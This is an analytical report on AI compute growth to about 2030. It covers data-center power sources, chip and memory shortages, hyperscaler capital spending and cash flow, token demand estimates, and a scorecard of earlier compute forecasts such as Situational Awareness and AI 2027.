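The site reached its first 239 megawatts in under eight months and 946 megawatts in under 16 months. It had unusual advantages, since xAI started with an existing building and put its gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. But other developers also build quickly. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* says that OpenAI's Stargate project had about 300 megawatts running at Abilene, Texas, in April 2026. By November the site had about 824 megawatts of IT load.

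The next sites are larger. Epoch AI projects that the five biggest, including Colossus 2, will have a combined IT load of 9.1 gigawatts by 2028, with almost 2.3 gigawatts at Microsoft's site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the total is more reliable than the figure for any one site.

Workers may become as scarce as turbines. About 5,000 people were building the 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has only about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple again. He thinks developers will respond by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers, with their wiring and cooling, so that crews on site have less to connect.

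### Ways around the grid

Many developers are building gas-fired power plants next to their data centers. Engineers call this "behind the meter" because the electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the generating capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 data center at about 1,300 megawatts, mostly from gas and batteries. The older Colossus 1 has about 200 megawatts of its own and 300 from the grid. According to Ostrovsky, xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days by installing turbines.

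A gas plant that serves a single data center needs spare generators, because it can't draw power from the grid when one fails. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30 to 70 percent more gas capacity than the data center needs. A 3-gigawatt site with a million B300s would therefore need 3.9 to 5.1 gigawatts of generators.

The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images showed that only about a fifth of the planned American projects had started clearing land or building. Large turbines are scarce, so the IEA doubts that on-site gas will be faster than a grid connection when many developers try it at once.

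Patel expects far more, estimating that about half of the capacity added by the end of the decade will be behind the meter and that on-site sources will provide hundreds of gigawatts in total. SemiAnalysis tracks the orders of 16 companies that make gas-powered generators, including the three makers of large turbines. Some of the others convert aircraft engines into turbines, and some make piston engines like those in trucks and ships. The cloud company Nebius is using ship engines to power a data center for Microsoft in New Jersey. Fuel cells and solar panels with batteries can also supply power on site.

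Patel's figure is partly a count of orders, which customers can cancel, while the IEA's is a forecast of plants in use. This difference can't explain all of the tenfold gap. Reaching the IEA's range would take 12 to 21 plants the size of Colossus 2's, and reaching 200 gigawatts would take more than 150.

Another approach is to use the existing grid more fully. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest days of summer, so much of it is idle the rest of the year. Ostrovsky writes that the US grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centers partly shut down during peak demand and cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25 percent, the equivalent of switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. He adds that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

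Utilities could instead meet the peaks with large batteries or extra power plants that run for only a few hours a year. Patel thinks this could free 20 percent of the US grid, or about 200 gigawatts, although he concedes that the regulation is difficult. The two gains overlap because both use the same idle capacity. Ostrovsky notes that current batteries run down after a few hours, so they suit short peaks better than long outages.

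| Approach | Possible gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On-site gas, IEA forecast | 15 to 27 GW by 2030 | Turbines and spare generators |
| All on-site sources, Patel's estimate | Hundreds of GW | Depends on many small suppliers |
| Data centers cut use at peak times | 76 GW | Operators have to shut down some servers |
| Grid batteries and peak-hour plants | Up to 200 GW | Regulation |
| Fuller use of data centers' grid connections | About 25 GW in 2030 | New backup systems |

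The last row assumes that data centers use 60 percent of their connections' capacity on average, instead of 50 percent. Under the Berkeley forecast, they would then need about 123 gigawatts of connections in 2030 instead of 148.

The IEA also expects data centers to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of their own batteries by 2030. Many of these will smooth out sudden changes in demand, since an AI data center's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second.

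Developers can also move to places with spare power. xAI took over an idle appliance factory for its first Memphis data center, and Patel thinks it chose the site partly for the nearby gas line and water supply. For the largest training runs, developers could link several sites. Epoch AI has worked out how a 10-gigawatt training run could use about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

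### Is power the binding limit?

Many analysts and AI companies think electricity supply is limiting AI's growth or could soon do so. Tom's Hardware quotes Gartner analyst Linglan Wang as saying that "AI capacity is now constrained by power availability". Anthropic argued in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and that the country's energy system wasn't equipped for such rapid growth. Also in 2025, Fortune cited a Goldman Sachs warning that the grid could severely restrict the industry.

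They can point to long queues for grid connections and to projects that developers have delayed or dropped. The IEA expects that some planned data centers will never open. Patel himself said in early 2026 that construction delays had kept Microsoft, Amazon, Google and several smaller cloud companies from delivering some of their promised capacity. But developers may seek power in several places and build in only one, so a cancelled project doesn't necessarily indicate a shortage. Synergy's list of future hyperscale sites has also kept growing.

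Local opposition is a growing risk. TechSpot reports that residents object to noise, water use and strain on the grid. Air pollution is another concern. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in neighborhoods near Colossus 1 after xAI installed gas turbines.

The effect on electricity bills is less clear. Wholesale prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76 percent in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers. Some industry observers blame the regional grid operator's forecasts instead, pointing out that Texas also has many new data centers but its prices rose much less. Between 2020 and 2025, prices in the states with the most data centers often rose less than the national average.

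So far, companies have responded to opposition by building elsewhere. Patel says that air permits are a challenge, but that developers can avoid much of the red tape in Texas and other sparsely populated areas. Building elsewhere would stop working if many states restricted data centers at once.

Patel's main argument against a power limit is that electricity is a small part of the cost of running a GPU. Over five years, an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and operate, including its share of the servers and building. Doubling the price of electricity raises that to about $1.50, so electricity makes up only about 7 percent of the cost. The ten-cent difference is realistic because an H100 and its share of the site need about 2 kilowatts, which implies an electricity price of about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

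An on-site plant is also affordable. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks data centers can pay as much as $3,500 for faster alternatives. A site with one gigawatt of IT load needs 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts in total. With the IEA's allowance for spare generators, that means 1.6 to 2.4 gigawatts of plant, which would cost $5.5 to $8.3 billion at the higher price. Dwarkesh Patel put the yearly rent for a gigawatt of AI computing at $10 to $13 billion, so the plant would cost five to ten months' rent. A company that expects to wait two years for the grid therefore has a strong reason to build one.

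But offering to pay more doesn't immediately create more turbines. If every developer bids for the same machines, higher prices mainly determine who gets them first. Patel's case depends on whether suppliers can expand, and he thinks they can because generators have much simpler supply chains than chips. Epoch AI also argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

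The next table gives a rough estimate of when this disagreement starts to matter. It takes Patel's 20 gigawatts of US additions in 2026, extends them at the recent growth rate of 1.9-fold a year, and adds 20 to 30 percent for cooling and losses.

| Year | IT load added | Site power added since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 GW | 24 to 26 GW |
| 2027 | 38 GW | 70 to 75 GW |
| 2028 | 72 GW | 156 to 169 GW |
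| 2029 | 137 GW | 320 to 350 GW |

The on-site gas generation described by the IEA and the flexible data centers described by Ostrovsky would together provide 91 to 103 gigawatts. That would cover the additions through 2027 but not 2028, and neither source is likely to be fully available by then. New power plants on the grid would supply some of the rest. By Patel's estimates, on-site generation and idle grid capacity could support growth until about 2029, when he expects a shortage of EUV machines to limit chip supply anyway.

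For now, chips appear scarcer than power. Memory prices have tripled, and TSMC is short of wafers and packaging. If power were the tighter limit, unused chips would pile up and their makers would struggle to raise prices. However, Broadcom's chief executive has wondered whether customers can deploy chips as fast as his company can ship them. Power is more likely to become the main limit in 2028 or later, if chip production keeps growing as it has and on-site generation stays near the IEA's forecast.

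### China has power but lacks chips

Electricity is less of a constraint in China. After touring the country's AI centers, Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, wrote on X in 2025 that people there "treated energy availability as a given", according to Fortune. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of power generation that could help China narrow the gap in AI. *China's Data Center Boom* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that the city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia plans nearly 90 data centers and has plentiful wind and solar power and no public opposition.

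Yet China has much less AI computing power than its data center capacity might suggest. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States at the end of 2026. China thus has more than two-fifths as much capacity as the United States, but has received only about a seventh as much AI computing power since 2022. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower.

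Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then uses Huawei's sales to work out which chips it contains. The paper estimates its computing capacity at 81,000 H100e, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e (3 to 13 percent).

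| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 113,000 | 440,000 | 3.9 |
| H100e per chip | 0.72 | 2.53 | 3.5 |
| Total H100e | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 14 |
| IT load | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| H100e per megawatt | 480 | 1,180 | 2.5 |

Colossus 2 has about four times as many chips as Horinger, and each is about three and a half times as fast. Even if Horinger had as much power as Colossus 2 and Huawei could find enough chips to use it all, the site would have only about 40 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, because its chips do less work per watt. The comparison may understate Colossus 2, since another Epoch AI estimate puts its IT load at 1,246 megawatts.

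Plentiful electricity hasn't made Horinger quick to build either. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing land in October 2023. The first AI building opened 20 months later, and the site reached 170 megawatts after 34 months. Colossus 2 added more than five times as much IT load in less than half the time. Other Chinese sites have gone up faster. Everlyn and colleagues report 100 megawatts in 12 months.

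The supply of chips may explain part of Horinger's slow growth. By August 2026 the site had used about 11 percent of all available Ascend 910C chips, and only about 76 percent of the racks in the surrounding district were occupied. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, a year after Colossus 2 is due to pass 1.8 million.

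## Can the spending continue?

AI computing can keep growing 2.5-fold a year only if spending on it grows by roughly 70 to 90 percent a year, because chips get cheaper much more slowly than capacity grows. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are on course to raise their capital spending by almost 80 percent in 2026, but forecasts for 2027 imply an increase of less than 40 percent. Three of the four companies now spend more cash than their operations bring in. Demand is strong, but a shortage of money may start to slow growth in 2027 or 2028, before shortages of electricity or EUV machines do.

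### What a unit of computing costs

A simple relation connects computing with money:

growth in spending = growth in computing bought ÷ growth in computing per dollar

At Epoch AI's prices, one H100e costs $25,000 when bought as an H100 and about $17,000 when bought as a B300. A company that buys a million H100e as H100s spends $25 billion. If it buys 2.5 million the next year as B300s, it spends $42.5 billion, or 70 percent more. If no cheaper chip appears the year after, the next 6.25 million cost $106 billion, 2.5 times the previous year's spending.

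The switch from H100s to B300s took about two and a half years, so it increased computing per dollar by an average of only about 17 percent a year. Buyers have done better by also choosing cheaper chips. If computing per dollar improves at its long-run rate of 30 percent a year, spending must grow 1.9-fold a year for computing to grow 2.5-fold. At the faster pace of improvement since 2023, spending must grow 1.7-fold.

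| Chip | Price | Cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | $17,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | $14,600 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | $10,800 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,700 | $5,000 |

The low prices of Google's and Amazon's chips exclude the companies' own design costs, but they still show how much of the industry's spending goes to Nvidia's profit. If buyers ran short of money, Nvidia could halve the price of a B200 and still charge almost three times what its components cost. The supply of computing would then fall proportionally less than spending. But halving the chip's price would cut the total investment in a finished data center by only about a quarter, because the chip accounts for less than half of it.

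### From $410 billion toward a trillion

Tom's Hardware puts the four companies' capital spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists their plans for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. SpaceX plans to spend up to $88 billion.

The four companies' combined spending guidance rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside companies were late in delivering capacity.

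Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports expected spending of $300 billion for Alphabet, about 50 percent more than in 2026. Alphabet has put off giving details until its next results. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a total of $1 trillion. Evercore and Bank of America also forecast $1 trillion in AI-related capital spending.

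| Year | Capital spending, four companies | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $410 billion | |
| 2026 (guidance) | $720 to $740 billion | 76 to 80 percent |
| 2027 (forecast) | About $1 trillion | 35 to 39 percent |

If spending grows 37 percent and chips improve by 30 to 49 percent per dollar, the computing these companies buy will grow 1.8- to 2.0-fold in 2027, not 2.5-fold. Spending would have to reach about $1.24 trillion to keep growing at 70 percent. The banks' figure of $1 trillion looks like a rough estimate, however, and their forecasts date from April, when the companies planned to spend less in 2026 than they do now.

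Capital spending also leaves out some construction. Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and it will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are providing about $33 billion, which doesn't appear in Meta's capital spending.

### Three trillion dollars in promises

The companies have also signed contracts for years ahead. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion in total, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) divides the total into $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion.

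The $3 trillion isn't comparable to a single year's capital spending. Almost half of Meta's total is for data center leases that haven't started, with payments spread over up to 30 years. The count includes some spending unrelated to data centers, such as consumer hardware at Meta and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon, and excludes existing debts and leases.

These promises help other companies borrow, according to a Morgan Stanley analysis described in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). A developer signs a long lease with a hyperscaler, shows it to lenders as proof of future income, and borrows the money to build. The hyperscaler pays nothing and records no debt until the lease begins. Morgan Stanley found about $3 trillion of such commitments at seven companies, on top of $770 billion in debts and leases already on their balance sheets.

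The total covers seven companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom, so it may count some chips twice, once when a hyperscaler orders them and again when Nvidia orders the parts. The contracts make a sudden stop in spending less likely, since cancelling would be expensive. But the companies could renegotiate them, and the suppliers' lenders would then share the losses.

### How much cash is left

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending. Alphabet's was negative $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and negative $9.1 billion in the third, when a European fine and a stock of TPU systems for sale also used cash. Amazon, Meta and SpaceX also had negative free cash flow that quarter, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, while Microsoft's stayed positive.

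Over the twelve months, the four large companies still had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent roughly $640 billion on capital projects, so their operations brought in about $700 billion in cash. The table assumes that this cash grows 25 percent a year, the rate at which Alphabet's revenue has been growing.

| | 2027 | 2028 |
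|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $0.88 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Capital spending, growing 37 percent a year | $1.00 trillion | $1.37 trillion |
| Shortfall | $0.12 trillion | $0.28 trillion |
| Capital spending, growing 70 percent a year | $1.24 trillion | $2.11 trillion |
| Shortfall | $0.37 trillion | $1.02 trillion |

Companies this profitable can cover the smaller shortfalls. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. But covering a shortfall of a trillion dollars in one year would take about twelve such sales. Growth of 70 percent could therefore continue through 2027, but in 2028 it would require either much higher AI revenue or borrowing on a scale these companies have never attempted.

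Investors have become less willing to wait for the spending to pay off. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11 percent in after-hours trading when it published its third-quarter results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost over $1 trillion in value, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from Intel. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares.

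The older businesses that pay for much of the construction are also growing more slowly. Google's search revenue grew 12 percent in the third quarter, down from 19 percent in the first. Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11 percent, the slowest since the company began reporting it separately in 2022, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). An earlier date for Amazon's annual Prime Day sale explains part of its slower growth.

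### Signs that demand is real

Cloud revenue is growing fast enough to make the spending plausible. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter and Azure $33.2 billion. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* puts AWS above $40 billion a quarter. At their reported growth rates, their combined quarterly revenue was about $37 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $150 billion a year.

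That can be compared with the yearly cost of the new equipment and buildings. About 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networks, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest goes to data centers, which last 7 to 40 years. If the same split applied to all $730 billion of the four companies' spending in 2026, and buildings lasted 20 years, depreciation on that year's purchases would be about $92 billion a year. If servers and networks lasted only four years, it would be about $131 billion.

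The extra revenue covers either amount, but it must also pay for electricity, staff and software. The comparison is also rough because Amazon builds warehouses too and Meta earns its money mainly from advertising. Still, it suggests that cloud revenue must keep rising by well over $100 billion a year just to justify current spending.

Rental prices are another sign of demand. The price of renting existing chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026, even though it should fall as faster chips arrive. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. If the whole payment were for Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying $5.70 an hour for each H100e. Even if the deal covered twice as much computing, the price would be $2.85, about double the $1.40 an hour it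 costs to own and run an H100.

Anthropic's sales help explain why it would pay so much. Its annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Its spending on computing reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending.

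### Tokens wanted and tokens supplied

Epoch AI tried to measure demand more directly by comparing the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people might want. To estimate supply, it imagined that every Nvidia Blackwell rack sold by the end of 2025 was running Kimi K2.6. These racks held about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

Calculations based only on chip specifications overestimated output, so Epoch AI adjusted them to fit 111 test runs of a near-identical model. In those tests, chips achieved about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed. The adjustment lowered the estimated output of a GB200 rack for short prompts from more than 600,000 tokens a second to about 400,000.

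| Prompt length | Tokens the racks could produce per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Epoch AI began its estimate of demand with software engineers, the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million tokens of output per person per day. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If all those daily users used tokens at the Meta or Apple rate, they would want between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

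Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. The tokens processed by Google, and those processed by all providers in an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View, have both grown about tenfold a year. Epoch AI projected that supply would grow 3.4-fold. If both rates hold, demand catches up after:

years = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

With 25,000-token prompts, typical of coding agents, demand reaches supply in about five months at the high estimate and just over three years at the low one. With 128,000-token prompts, the high estimate of demand is already eight times supply, and the low one reaches supply in ten months. Inference capacity was later measured to have grown 4.6-fold, which changes the range for 25,000-token prompts to between six months and more than four years. A shortage of computing for long coding tasks therefore looks likely, but its date is very uncertain.

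The demand figures describe possible use rather than actual spending. At the prices behind the Apple example, a million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $60. If 14 million engineers each used that much on 250 working days, they would spend around $210 billion a year. If they each spent Apple's $300 a day, the total would exceed $1 trillion a year, enough to pay for the whole build-out. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn perhaps a tenth of that. Few employers are as rich as Apple and Meta, and many of the tokens Google processes are for search summaries that users get free.

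Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users toward smaller ones. Smaller models need less computing for the same task, so the number of tokens can grow tenfold while demand for chips grows much less.

### Customers who lose money

The strongest evidence of demand is fragile because it comes from only two developers. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the large cloud companies have yet to fulfil. If either could not pay, its suppliers would not receive the revenue for which they had built data centers.

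OpenAI was still spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned in the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web reported in November that the company took in $10 billion that quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. In December, Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two months is too short to establish a trend. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on computing alone in 2026.

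Some of the cloud companies' revenue also comes from money they invested in AI developers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it on renting the same company's servers, cloud revenue rises by $10 billion without any new money from the people who use AI. These investments can still pay off, as Anthropic's sales suggest, but they make revenue and order books a less reliable guide to outside demand.

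Suppliers may soon lend to their customers in other ways. IT之家 reports that Oracle, the first large technology company whose free cash flow turned negative because of AI data centers, plans to use supplier financing and advance payments from customers. Oracle expects positive free cash flow again in 2028. Supplier financing lets construction continue when the buyer is short of cash, but it exposes the supplier to losses if the buyer's own customers stop paying.

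A sharp fall in spending would affect more than the technology industry. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimates that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, or almost 40 percent of the total. That is more than computer investment contributed at the peak of the dot-com boom.

The size of the world economy also limits spending, even if confidence stays high. A trillion dollars is almost 1 percent of the world's yearly output. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and grew 70 percent a year, it would pass $4.9 trillion in 2030, or about 4 to 5 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI argues that growth this fast is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

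### If spending merely held level

Computing capacity would keep growing for years even if spending stopped rising, because companies would still add chips and each dollar would buy more computing. The table starts from a stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and assumes 2.6-fold growth in 2026, which means sales of 32 million H100e that year. Spending then stays level while computing per dollar improves 30 percent a year. The last column shows the stock if sales instead keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

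| End of year | Stock with level spending | Growth in the year | Stock if sales grow 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 52 million | 2.6 times | 52 million |
| 2027 | 94 million | 1.8 times | 132 million |
| 2028 | 148 million | 1.6 times | 332 million |
| 2029 | 218 million | 1.5 times | 832 million |
| 2030 | 309 million | 1.4 times | 2,082 million |

If spending stayed level, the world would have about six times as much AI computing in 2030 as in 2026, but only a seventh of what the current trend would produce. If chips lasted four years, the 2030 stock would be about 257 million. If they also stopped getting cheaper, it would be 128 million, and capacity would then stop growing because every new chip would replace an old one.

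## What have forecasters expected, and how have they done?

The main forecasts from 2024 and 2025 were roughly right about how much AI computing capacity the world would have by now, though the most detailed one was slightly too low. They were less accurate about how much power the chips would need and which shortages would come first. The forecasts differed most on whether growth will slow sharply around 2028, which is still unresolved. This matters for AI developers because the leading ones have been adding computing capacity at a faster rate than the world's supply has grown, and they can do that for only a few more years.

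### Forecasts for 2024 to 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest early forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* assumes that global AI investment will roughly double every year from about $150 billion in 2024. At that pace, chipmakers would ship 5 to 10 million H100 equivalents in 2024, tens of millions in 2026, 100 million in 2028 and many hundreds of millions in 2030.

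Aschenbrenner's table gives figures in H100 equivalents (H100e), though people often quote the last figure as hundreds of millions of GPUs. The average AI chip Nvidia sold in 2025 was equivalent to two H100s. If speed per chip rises 35 percent a year, the average chip in 2030 will be equivalent to about nine, and 300 million H100e will be about 33 million chips.

The early part of this forecast has held up. Epoch AI's data show sales of about 5.2 million H100e in 2024, at the low end of the forecast range. Sales are on course to reach about 32 million in 2026. Aschenbrenner expected about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026, and the four largest spenders alone plan $720 to $740 billion of capital spending, though not all of it is for AI.

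Aschenbrenner's estimate for electricity was a little high. He expected AI to use 5 percent of US electricity in 2026. Gartner's figures imply that AI servers will use about 173 TWh worldwide this year. If 72 percent of that is used in the United States, the servers there will use about 3 percent of the country's electricity, not counting cooling.

Aschenbrenner separately forecast the size of the largest training clusters, which had been growing about 3.2-fold a year. He expected a cluster of a million H100e, drawing about a gigawatt, around 2026. Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100e and 946 megawatts in the middle of that year. His forecasts of 10 gigawatts around 2028 and 100 around 2030 look much less likely to come true. The five largest sites Epoch AI tracks should total only 9.1 gigawatts by 2028. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, based on work with EPRI, forecasts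 that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

The most detailed forecast belongs to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected the stock of AI computing to grow from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. The growth comes from two factors:

growth in stock = 1.35 (computing per unit of chip area) × 1.65 (chip area produced) ≈ 2.2

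For the first factor, Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 with 2.4 times the chip area. That is 2.5 times as much computing per unit of area in three years, or growth of about 35 percent a year. For the second, he expected makers of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to double their capacity every year, but he also expected harder manufacturing to offset part of the gain.

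The next table compares the forecast with later estimates. The 2024 figure is based on Epoch AI's finding that the stock tripled in 2025, and the 2026 figure is based on an assumption of 2.6-fold growth.

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 52 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | |

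The forecast for 2025 was only 10 percent too low, partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started from a larger stock than Epoch AI's data show and expected it to grow 2.1-fold during the year instead of threefold. Both estimate that 5 million H100e were sold in 2024, so the difference in starting stock lies in older chips, which Epoch AI counts incompletely. Dean's starting figure may therefore be more accurate than this comparison suggests.

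The forecast for the end of 2027 will probably also be too low. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock would reach 94 million that year. Sales would need to be only 1.5 times those of 2026 for the stock to reach 100 million.

Dean was much further off on power. He expected AI data centers to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI calculates that the chips sold by then would need about 30 at full load. He assumed 750 watts per H100e, including cooling. Even a B200, one of Nvidia's most efficient chips, needs about 1,000 to 1,150 watts.

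Dean also considered H100e a good proxy for the capacity to run finished models. Li found that capacity for running AI agents has lately grown much faster than H100e, so the proxy has become less accurate.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged growth in computing to be "mostly on pace", while AI progress as a whole was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed. The possible exception was the largest training run. The forecasters estimated, with great uncertainty, that no leading company had yet used substantially more computing for one model than OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put overall progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. One of the forecasters had also raised his expectations for AI capital spending since December.

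*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside review of Aschenbrenner's essays, rated three of their eight major predictions as on track and only one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, has little to do with chip supply.

### Power, chips or money?

Forecasters have disagreed more about what will slow the growth. Aschenbrenner thought power was probably the biggest constraint on supply, and chips a smaller one because AI used less than a tenth of TSMC's most advanced output. He expected packaging and memory to be short in the near term, and they have been. He proposed using natural gas for power, which for a 100-gigawatt cluster would require about 1,200 new wells and roughly $100 billion of power plants. Developers have since turned to gas on a smaller scale. But memory and wafers have so far been scarcer than electricity.

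Dean correctly expected memory and packaging to limit production, but he thought a shortage of wafers was very unlikely before 2028. By September 2026, TSMC was short of 3 nm capacity. Dean had treated TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm production as one pool and expected AI to use at most about 40 percent of it by 2027, so he missed the shortage that resulted when the newest AI chips all moved to 3 nm at once.

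Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can scaling continue through 2030?* treated chips and power as separate caps, with the lower one setting the limit. With this approach, forecasters don't have to guess the main bottleneck in advance, which is useful because it has moved from packaging to memory and may move again. But the caps are not fully independent, since more efficient chips allow more computing with the same power.

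The study's predictions for 2030 can't be scored yet, but some of its estimates for the start of 2024 can. Its ranges for Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon, as cited by Dean, add up to between 1.1 and 4.0 million H100e. In Epoch AI's later data, those four companies and Oracle together had about 1.6 million in early 2024, which is within the range but well below its middle.

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that money will set the limit. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s. In 2025 Nesov expected its site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, making it about 160 times as fast. That is growth of 3.55-fold a year:

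160^(1/4) ≈ 3.55

Computing per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of this growth comes from larger budgets. The leading training systems cost $4 to $5 billion in 2024, and Nesov estimated Abilene's cost at $22 to $28 billion. At the same pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by 2030.

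If budgets stop rising, the growth of training systems falls to 1.4-fold a year. A 2,000-fold increase, which takes six years at 3.55-fold a year, would then take more than 22, so another increase as large as the one between 2022 and 2028 would take until about 2050.

The near-term part of this forecast was good. Abilene had about 824 megawatts of IT load in November 2026, enough for roughly 395,000 B200s. The prediction of a slowdown remains untested because spending is still rising quickly.

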